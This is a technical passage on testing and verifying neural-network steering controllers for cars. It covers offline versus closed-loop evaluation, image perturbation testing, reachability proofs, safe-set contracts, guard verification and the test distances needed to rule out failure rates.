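In town, stopping is often the best response. Braking at a moderate 3 m/s² from 10 m/s, the example car stops in 3.3 seconds over 17 m, so a three-second warning is almost enough.

On a motorway, the danger is being hit from behind. Suppose another car follows the example car at 30 m/s with a gap of 30 m, and its driver takes 1.5 seconds to react. If the example car brakes at 8 m/s² and the other driver then brakes equally hard, the cars collide after 3.25 seconds with a speed difference of 12 m/s. If the example car brakes at 3 m/s², the driver behind can avoid a collision by braking at about 3.3 m/s². *Impact of machine learning on safety monitors* notes that vehicles frequently hit a hard-braking car from behind in road tests of some autonomous vehicles. A false alarm that triggers emergency braking can therefore cause an accident that would not otherwise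 have happened.

A car that stops in its lane can be hit from behind, however gently it braked. In fog with 60 m of visibility, a driver approaching at 30 m/s who needs 1.5 seconds to react and then brakes at 8 m/s² reaches the stopped car at 26 m/s. Only drivers travelling below about 21 m/s can stop in time. The fog that makes the steering network unreliable also hides the stopped car from other drivers. Stopping just after a bend, in a tunnel or on a level crossing is similarly dangerous, so a controlled stop should if possible end on the hard shoulder or at an exit. Reaching either takes longer and requires a controller that can change lanes.

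Designers can use two thresholds to reduce both the risk of stopping and the harm from false alarms. At the lower threshold, the car alerts the driver and slows gently from 30 to 20 m/s, which takes 3.3 seconds at 3 m/s². Slowing gives the driver more time, because the surplus angle of 0.142° from the training example takes 2.2 seconds to bring the car to the lane marking at 20 m/s, compared with 1.5 seconds at 30 m/s. The car stops only at the higher threshold or if the driver does not respond.

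## Testing and verifying the controller before it drives

Guards and monitors catch some errors on the road, but a team must first judge whether the controller is fit to drive there. Testing usually starts by measuring the network's error on recordings, which takes the fewest resources, and then moves on to altered recordings and closed-loop simulation. For small networks and for guards, engineers can also try to prove that no situation within stated assumptions leads to a dangerous command.

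### Error against recordings

Comparing a network's output with held-out recordings takes minutes and exposes gross faults, such as a wrong sign or unit. Codevilla, López and colleagues (2018), in *On Offline Evaluation of Vision-based Driving Models*, tested how well the error on recordings predicts driving performance. They trained steering networks of various designs on data drawn from 80 hours of simulated driving in CARLA. Each network then steered through 25 trips in a town with other traffic, while a program handled throttle and brake. The team compared each network's error on recordings with the share of trips it completed, the distance it covered towards the goal and the distance it drove between infractions.

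A network's error on the recordings was only weakly related to how well it drove. Two networks with the same error could drive very differently, and some with a very low error drove disastrously. The relation was weakest in the most common setup, where a single forward-facing camera records an expert driving.

Part of the reason is that an average ignores the order of the errors. Suppose one network alternates between steering 0.1° too far left and 0.1° too far right, switching ten times a second, while another always steers 0.1° too far left. Their mean squared errors are identical. At 30 m/s, with no correction, the alternating errors move the example car 6 cm sideways in two seconds and the constant error moves it 1.2 m.

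Codevilla and colleagues therefore tried other measures. One multiplies each error by the speed and adds up the signed results over several frames, so that alternating errors cancel. Over 20 frames at 30 m/s, the first network scores zero and the second scores 60. Another counts the frames in which the error exceeds a fixed share of the driver's angle. If that share is 10 percent, the tolerance in the 600 m bend is 0.026°. A third sorts every angle into left, straight or right and counts wrong classifications. This can work in a town, but on a motorway any threshold above 0.52° would class every angle within the example car's limit as straight.

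Better error measures raised the correlation with driving performance by more than 60 percent over mean squared error. Testing on images from cameras pointed 30° to the left and right also helped, presumably because these images look more like the view from a car that has drifted.

Aich, Kulkarni and Ohn-Bar (2025), in *Scalable Offline Metrics for Autonomous Driving*, repeated the comparison with more towns, harder manoeuvres and more kinds of infraction, and found an even weaker relation than earlier studies. They propose giving more weight to errors in frames where the network is uncertain, as measured with Monte Carlo dropout. This improved the correlation by over 13 percent in simulation and by more on a small radio-controlled car. A 13 percent gain would raise a correlation of 0.5 to only about 0.57.

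The same problem affects networks that output a path. *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (2026) compared eight driving methods by their path error on recordings and their driving in the closed-loop benchmark Bench2Drive. The rank correlation was −0.36, where −1 would mean that methods with smaller path errors always drove better, and zero would mean that the two rankings were unrelated. This result could easily arise by chance, but eight methods are too few to rule out a useful relation, since a rough 95 percent interval runs from about −0.9 to +0.5.

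*DriveE2E* (2025), a closed-loop benchmark built from real traffic, shows how testing on recordings can mislead a team choosing between networks. The VAD model had the smallest average path error, 0.89 m, but the UniAD model drove best. The model with the largest path error also drove worst. A poor result on recordings is therefore a sensible reason to reject a network, but a good result is not enough to accept one.

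The choice of pass threshold can make faults even harder to detect. In *Comparing Offline and Online Testing of Deep Neural Networks* (2019), a steering network passed the test on recordings if its average error was below 2.5°, and passed the closed-loop test if it stayed within about a metre of the lane centre. At 30 m/s, a steady error of 2.5° would require a lateral acceleration of 14.6 m/s², more than tyres can deliver on dry asphalt. *Can Offline Testing of Deep Neural Networks Replace Their Online Testing?* (2021) extends the evidence to more than 700 scenarios and about 350 hours of simulation. The two kinds of test frequently disagreed, and tests on recordings often missed faults because errors cannot accumulate in a recording.

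### Rain, fog and blur

Recordings contain little bad weather, so engineers alter the images they have. Rain, fog or blur does not change where the road goes, so the steering angle should barely change, and nobody has to label the new images. Tian and colleagues, who examined the Udacity entries Rambo, Chauffeur and Epoch, built this rule into a tool called DeepTest. If y is the driver's angle, f′ the network's output for the altered image and MSE the network's mean squared error on the original images, DeepTest reports a failure when

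(f′ − y)² > λ · MSE

The factor λ sets the tolerance, and the number of failures depends heavily on it:

| λ | Rain | Fog | Simple changes, such as blur, brightness and small shifts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6,133 | 9,018 | 23,391 |
| 5 | 741 | 4,448 | 330 |
| 10 | 63 | 2,801 | 3 |

At λ = 5, the tool reported 6,339 failures, including 820 from combinations of changes. The team checked them by hand and judged 130, or 2 percent, to be false, though it calls this review subjective. Rambo accounted for 4,112 of the fog failures and Chauffeur for 650 of the rain failures. Each failure is counted per image, so one weakness in a network can produce thousands of failures.

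Even at λ = 5, the tolerance is wide. For Chauffeur's error of 0.06, the rule permits a deviation of 13.7° at the road wheels, or 3.4° if 0.06 is really the root mean square error. Even 3.4° is far too much on a motorway. The rule also favours inaccurate networks, because a larger error on the original images widens the tolerance. Epoch's tolerance, with an error of 0.10, is about 40 percent wider than Rambo's, with an error of 0.05.

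A tolerance based on the car's motion avoids both faults. For example, engineers could allow any steering error that moves the car sideways by at most 0.3 m in one second. For the example car, the steering angle could be off by up to 0.93° at 10 m/s but only 0.10° at 30 m/s. These limits are the same for every network.

DeepTest looks for useful combinations of changes by tracking neuron coverage, the share of the network's units activated in at least one test. Tian and colleagues assume that newly active units indicate new behaviour. Their measurements support this only in part, because coverage correlated strongly with the steering angle in Epoch (rank correlation 0.78) but weakly in Chauffeur and Rambo (about −0.1). High coverage is therefore poor evidence that a test set is complete.

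The failures can serve as training data. Retraining Epoch with two-thirds of the fog and rain images lowered its mean squared error on the remaining third from 0.18 to 0.10 for fog and from 0.13 to 0.07 for rain. Both sets of images came from the same recording and were made with the same image-editing effects, so the improvement may not carry over to real fog.

Small deliberate changes to an image can also mislead a steering network. In *Are Self-Driving Cars Secure?*, Chernikova, Oprea and colleagues (2019) report that such changes multiplied the squared error by up to 69, with a median of 2.4 over 100 test images.

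### Closed-loop simulation

The usual headline result of closed-loop tests in CARLA is the driving score. For N routes, with Rᵢ the percentage of route i that the car completes and Pᵢ a factor that falls below 1 with each infraction,

driving score = (1/N) · Σ Rᵢ · Pᵢ

If a collision multiplies the score by 0.6, a car that finishes its route after one collision scores 60, the same as a car that stops safely after 60 percent of the route. Judging safety therefore requires separate counts of each type of infraction. For a steering controller, the most relevant count is how often the wheels leave the assigned lane. CARLA's "route deviation" registers only when the car is more than 30 m off its route, so it can't measure lane keeping.

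In NAVSIM, unlike some other benchmarks, the other vehicles only replay their recorded paths. Its score combines collisions, time to collision, staying on the road, progress and comfort. In the comparison of eight methods, this score had a rank correlation of 0.90 with the driving score on Bench2Drive, which made it a much better guide to that score than path error. The progress part alone had a correlation of 0.83, and the collision part only 0.45. Almost all the methods avoided nearly every collision in NAVSIM, which left few differences to measure. Some methods also changed places in the ranking because extra caution reduced their progress.

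*iPad* (2025), which introduces a driving network of that name, tested 20 checkpoints of each of two versions of the network. Checkpoints with better collision scores on replayed traffic tended to drive worse on Bench2Drive, a closed-loop test. The paper suggests this is because real drivers react to the car, while replayed ones do not. Checkpoints with better comfort scores also tended to drive worse on Bench2Drive, probably because many of its scenes require hard braking. Choosing the checkpoint with the gentlest steering and braking could therefore favor one that fails in an emergency.

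Recent evaluations report other measures besides collisions and completed routes. *Stabilizing Trajectory Outputs in End-to-End Autonomous Driving via SC-IMM Based Teacher Signals* (2026) includes steering jerk and variations in curvature and speed, because a path that changes from one moment to the next can make the steering unstable even if the car stays in its lane. These measures also indicate how often a jerk limit will take effect.

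No single benchmark covers everything, so KE:SAI tested one driving network on six of them without changing its weights. Each benchmark has its own scale from 0 to 100, so scores cannot be compared across benchmarks. Using the same weights throughout at least makes it harder to tune a network to the quirks of one simulator.

Even UniAD, the best driver in *DriveE2E*, completed only 47 percent of its scenes successfully. Such benchmarks are useful for ranking research models, but they contain too little driving to establish a low failure rate. Longest6, which Aich and colleagues used, has 36 routes averaging 1.5 km, or 54 km in all.

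Developers can use a simulator to test the controller from states that recordings rarely contain. For instance, they could start the example car 0.6 m off centre and drifting outwards as it enters the 600 m bend, then repeat the run at several speeds and levels of grip. Running every case with and without the guard shows which failures the guard prevents and which it causes.

### Calculating every possible output

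Simulation can miss a dangerous case that lies between two tested ones, no matter how many cases a team runs. Output-range analysis covers all inputs within a stated range at once by calculating with ranges instead of single numbers.

Take a tiny network whose only input is x, the car's distance in metres to the left of the lane centre. It has two units, h₁ = max(0, 2x) and h₂ = max(0, 1 − 2x), and outputs a steering angle in degrees, with negative values to the right:

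δ = −0.3 · h₁ − 0.1 · h₂

If x lies between 0.2 and 0.4, h₁ lies between 0.4 and 0.8, and h₂ between 0.2 and 0.6. The output therefore lies between −0.30° and −0.14°. This proves that, in this range, the network always steers back towards the centre and never exceeds the 0.52° limit at 30 m/s.

The true outputs run from −0.26° to −0.18°. The calculated range is wider because it combines the largest h₁ with the largest h₂, which never occur at the same distance. If the permitted maximum were 0.29°, the proof would fail even though the network is safe. Splitting the input into 0.2 to 0.3 and 0.3 to 0.4 narrows the calculated range to between −0.28° and −0.16°, so the proof succeeds. A real network needs many more splits, and the number can grow quickly with the number of inputs.

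Verification of a camera network usually covers a small region around one image, meaning slightly different versions of that image. A program searches the region for an image that changes the steering decision, for example from "left" to "straight". This method works on NVIDIA's DAVE-2 design and can find such images if the region contains any. If the search finds none, the decision is stable around the original image but may still be wrong. A network that steers toward a parked trailer in every image of the region would pass. Each result also applies only to images close to the original, while DAVE-2 processes 30 images a second.

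Safety on the road depends on where a sequence of commands takes the car. Reachability analysis therefore follows the whole set of possible states:

1. Start with every state the car might be in, for example 0.2 to 0.4 m left of centre and parallel to the lane.
2. Calculate the range of steering angles that the network can output in these states.
3. Use a model of the car to calculate every state that these angles can lead to.
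4. Repeat from the new set, and check at each step that it contains no unsafe state.

With the tiny network at 30 m/s, the example car is 0.19 to 0.40 m left of centre after 0.1 seconds and moving right at 0.08 to 0.17 m/s. If the software stores these as two separate ranges, it doesn't record which distances go with which speeds. The next step then includes states the car cannot reach, and this excess can grow with every step. If the calculated set of states touches the lane line, the proof fails, but the car may still be safe.

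### Proofs for a lidar-steered car

Ivanov, Carpenter and colleagues (2019), in *Case Study*, applied reachability analysis to a learned steering controller and then drove the real vehicle, a one-tenth-scale racing car that travelled at up to 2.4 m/s through corridors with right-angled bends. Ten times a second, a network turned lidar distances into a steering angle of at most 15° to either side. The team wanted to prove that the car, starting anywhere in a strip 20 cm wide, would stay at least 0.3 m from the walls for seven seconds, long enough to get through a bend.

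The proof needed a bicycle model of the car and a formula for the distance each lidar ray measures, which in a corridor with known walls depends only on the car's position and heading. Rays that meet a wall at a shallow angle or land near a corner are much harder to handle than others. With a wall one metre to the side, a ray that meets it at 15° measures 3.9 m, but if the heading is uncertain by 1° either way, the distance can be anything from 3.6 to 4.1 m. Near a corner, the same uncertainty can mean that a ray might hit either wall, and the software has to follow each possibility separately.

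The team used reinforcement learning to train small networks, with two layers of 64 or 128 units, using the DDPG algorithm and the newer TD3. To keep the calculated sets tight, it divided the starting strip into 40 or 100 pieces. With 21 lidar rays, each piece took between 1 and 2.5 hours on average, and the proof succeeded for seven of twelve networks. With 41 rays, each piece took 3.3 hours on average, and the proof remained incomplete because two of the 100 pieces had not finished after 24 hours. No proof succeeded with 61 rays, far fewer than the 1,081 in a full lidar scan. Only about a tenth of the computing time went to the network, and most of the rest went to the models of the car and the lidar.

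The team then drove each of the twelve 21-ray networks ten times in a real corridor with the reflective surfaces covered and ten times with them uncovered. The table gives the number of runs in which the car did not hit a wall.

| Networks | Surfaces covered | Surfaces uncovered |
|---|---|---|
| DDPG, proof succeeded (2 networks) | 18 of 20 | 2 of 20 |
| DDPG, no proof (4 networks) | 36 of 40 | 20 of 40 |
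| TD3, proof succeeded (5 networks) | 46 of 50 | 45 of 50 |
| TD3, no proof (1 network) | 9 of 10 | 9 of 10 |

With the surfaces covered, about 90 percent of the runs were safe. The verified networks had no advantage: they were safe in 64 of 70 runs (91 percent), compared with 45 of 50 (90 percent) for the others. Ivanov and colleagues nonetheless see the overall result as evidence of a strong link between verification and safe driving. A missing proof does not mean that a network is unsafe, since the verification software ran out of time in four cases and crashed in one.

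With the surfaces uncovered, two verified networks were safe in 0 and 2 of 10 runs, while an unverified network trained with the same algorithm was safe in 8. The five verified TD3 networks were each safe in 9. In this experiment, the training algorithm predicted safety better than the proof did. The difficulty of the proof gave some warning, because the two verified networks that failed had needed the smallest pieces, a sign that their steering was sensitive to small changes.

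The proofs are correct, but they assume that every lidar distance matches the formula. A reflective surface can break that assumption by deflecting a ray, which makes the wall appear to be missing. When the team removed five rays near the bend in simulation, the two DDPG networks it tested stayed safe in 24 and 51 percent of runs, and the two TD3 networks in 75 and 83 percent. The team could not train a network that handled such faults reliably.

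A safety proof for the network therefore holds only if its assumptions do, and engineers have to test those separately. Here they would measure how often rays go missing in the corridors where the car will drive. They could also have a monitor check the assumption while the car drives and, for example, raise an alarm when several neighbouring rays suddenly detect no wall.

Verifying a controller that steers by camera on a motorway is even harder than verifying one that steers by lidar in a corridor. In the corridor, a short formula gives the lidar distances for any position of the car. No comparable formula exists for the millions of pixel values that a camera records, which vary with weather, light and traffic.

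### Contracts and safe sets

*Compositional code-level safety verification for automated driving controllers* (Nenchev, Imrie and colleagues, 2025) presents CoCoSaFe, a framework that checks a single step instead of following the car over many. It first calculates a safe set, in which every state has at least one permitted command that keeps the car inside the set. It then checks whether the controller's own command always keeps the car inside the set for the next 0.2-second step. If it does, the car cannot leave the set in any later step either, provided the model is right.

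The framework also treats steering and speed separately, which keeps each proof small. The two controllers depend on each other, because no steering controller can hold a lane if the car enters a bend too fast. A contract therefore states what each may assume about the other. The speed controller must keep the speed low enough for the curvature and the available grip, and the steering controller must keep the curvature within its bounds. Engineers can then verify each controller separately, and changing one does not require a new proof of the other as long as the contract still holds.

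The team applied the method to three conventional lane-keeping controllers and four controllers for the distance to the car ahead, one of them a neural network. These are the steering results and the one for the network:

| Controller | Lines of code | Result | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steering in proportion to the present and accumulated errors | 8 | Counterexample found | 2.5 minutes |
| Steering by a geometric rule | 12 | Counterexample found | 4.9 minutes |
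| Steering by planning three steps ahead | 1,521 | Proved safe | 7.8 minutes |
| Distance control by a neural network | 1,672 | Counterexample found | 21.4 minutes |

The geometric controller also passed after the team doubled one of its settings. The counterexamples for steering were states with high speed and a large heading error, where the controller turned the car too little. Engineers can use these states as simulation tests. For a learned controller, they can also reveal gaps in the training data.

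None of the lane-keeping controllers was a neural network. The only network had 151 parameters, and DAVE-2 has about 1,650 times as many. Even so, the general-purpose code checker did not finish checking the network in an hour. The team therefore checked the surrounding code with a smaller stand-in network and used a specialised tool to check the real one, which took the tool a minute. This approach makes it practical to verify small networks, but it provides no proof for a learned steering controller.

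CoCoSaFe assumes perfect perception, so the controller always receives the car's exact position and heading. Its lane rule requires the centre of the rear axle to stay within 2 m of the lane centre. In a 3.5 m lane, the example car could satisfy that rule with its side 1.15 m over the line. With the assumed friction coefficient of 0.8, the contract also permits lateral accelerations of up to 7.8 m/s², far beyond the range in which Polack and colleagues trust a model without tyre slip. To prove safety for motorway driving, a team would have to tighten both limits and calculate new safe sets.

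### Proving the guard

If a guard checks every command, engineers can try to prove the guard correct instead of the network. They have to show that the guard's output satisfies the limit for every possible command, including an invalid number. The proof doesn't depend on the network's size or involve camera images. For the lane filter described earlier, the inputs are the command, the speed, the distance to the line, the drift speed and the curvature of the road.

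Nenchev and colleagues point out that their safe sets can serve as such a supervisor in the car. At 130 km/h, the highest speed they considered, eight inequalities describe the safe set for steering. A computer can check them in far less time than the network needs to process one image.

The proof still assumes that the lane measurement is correct, just as the racing-car proofs depended on the lidar. It also assumes that the tyres and steering motor respond as the model predicts. Engineers can replace these assumptions with error bounds, but they then need tests to show that the bounds hold.

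### How many kilometres without an incident

Driving tests can support a claim about the complete car without a model, provided they are long enough. Suppose dangerous failures occur independently at a constant rate of r per kilometre. The probability of seeing none in n kilometres is e^(−r·n). If this probability is 5 percent or less and the car has had no failure, engineers can rule out a rate of r or higher with 95 percent confidence. Setting e^(−r·n) to 0.05 gives r · n = ln(20), which is almost exactly 3, so

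n = 3 / r

Statisticians call this the rule of three. At the example car's motorway speed of 108 km/h, it gives these distances:

| Failure rate to rule out | Distance without a failure | One car driving without a break | 100 cars driving 8 hours a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| One in 10,000 km | 30,000 km | 12 days | Less than a day |
| One in a million km | 3 million km | 3.2 years | 35 days |
| One in 100 million km | 300 million km | 317 years | 9.5 years |

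If r is the target failure rate per kilometre, a single failure in testing raises the required distance from 3/r to about 4.7/r kilometres. A team aiming for one failure per million kilometres would then need about 4.7 million kilometres of testing. By the same rule, a run without failures over the 54 km of Longest6 routes would rule out only failure rates of one per 18 km or higher.

The test kilometres also have to resemble those that the car will drive later. Three million kilometres on dry roads provide no evidence about snow, and driving the same distance in simulation provides evidence only about the simulator. Retraining can make the network fail in new places, so strictly the count starts again with each new version. Testing for a failure rate of one in a million kilometres takes the fleet of 100 cars 35 days, so if a new version came out every month, the tests could not finish before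 the next one arrived.

Testing the network and its guard separately can shorten the campaign dramatically. To rule out one unblocked dangerous command in a million kilometres, the team could do the following:

1. Drive 3,000 km without a dangerous command from the network, which rules out a rate of one in 1,000 km.
2. Feed the guard 3,000 dangerous commands and confirm that it stops them all, which rules out a miss rate of one in 1,000.

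Multiplying the two rates gives a rate of one per million kilometres. Each result has 95 percent confidence, so both hold with at least 90 percent confidence. The driving takes 28 hours at motorway speed instead of more than three years.

The multiplication is valid only if the guard misses the network's real errors no more often than it misses the injected test commands. Injected commands normally come with a correct lane measurement, so they do not reveal camera errors that mislead both the network and the guard. If such errors let a dangerous command through once in 100,000 km, the true rate is ten times the target, even if the guard stops every injected command.

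Ruling out shared errors at a rate of one per million kilometres again takes three million kilometres of driving, but ordinary human-driven cars can cover that distance instead of the network. They can record the camera's lane measurement alongside one from a second source, such as lidar or a precise map, and software can search the recordings for large differences. People seldom drive close to the lane line, so the team would still need a test track or simulator to check the measurement there.
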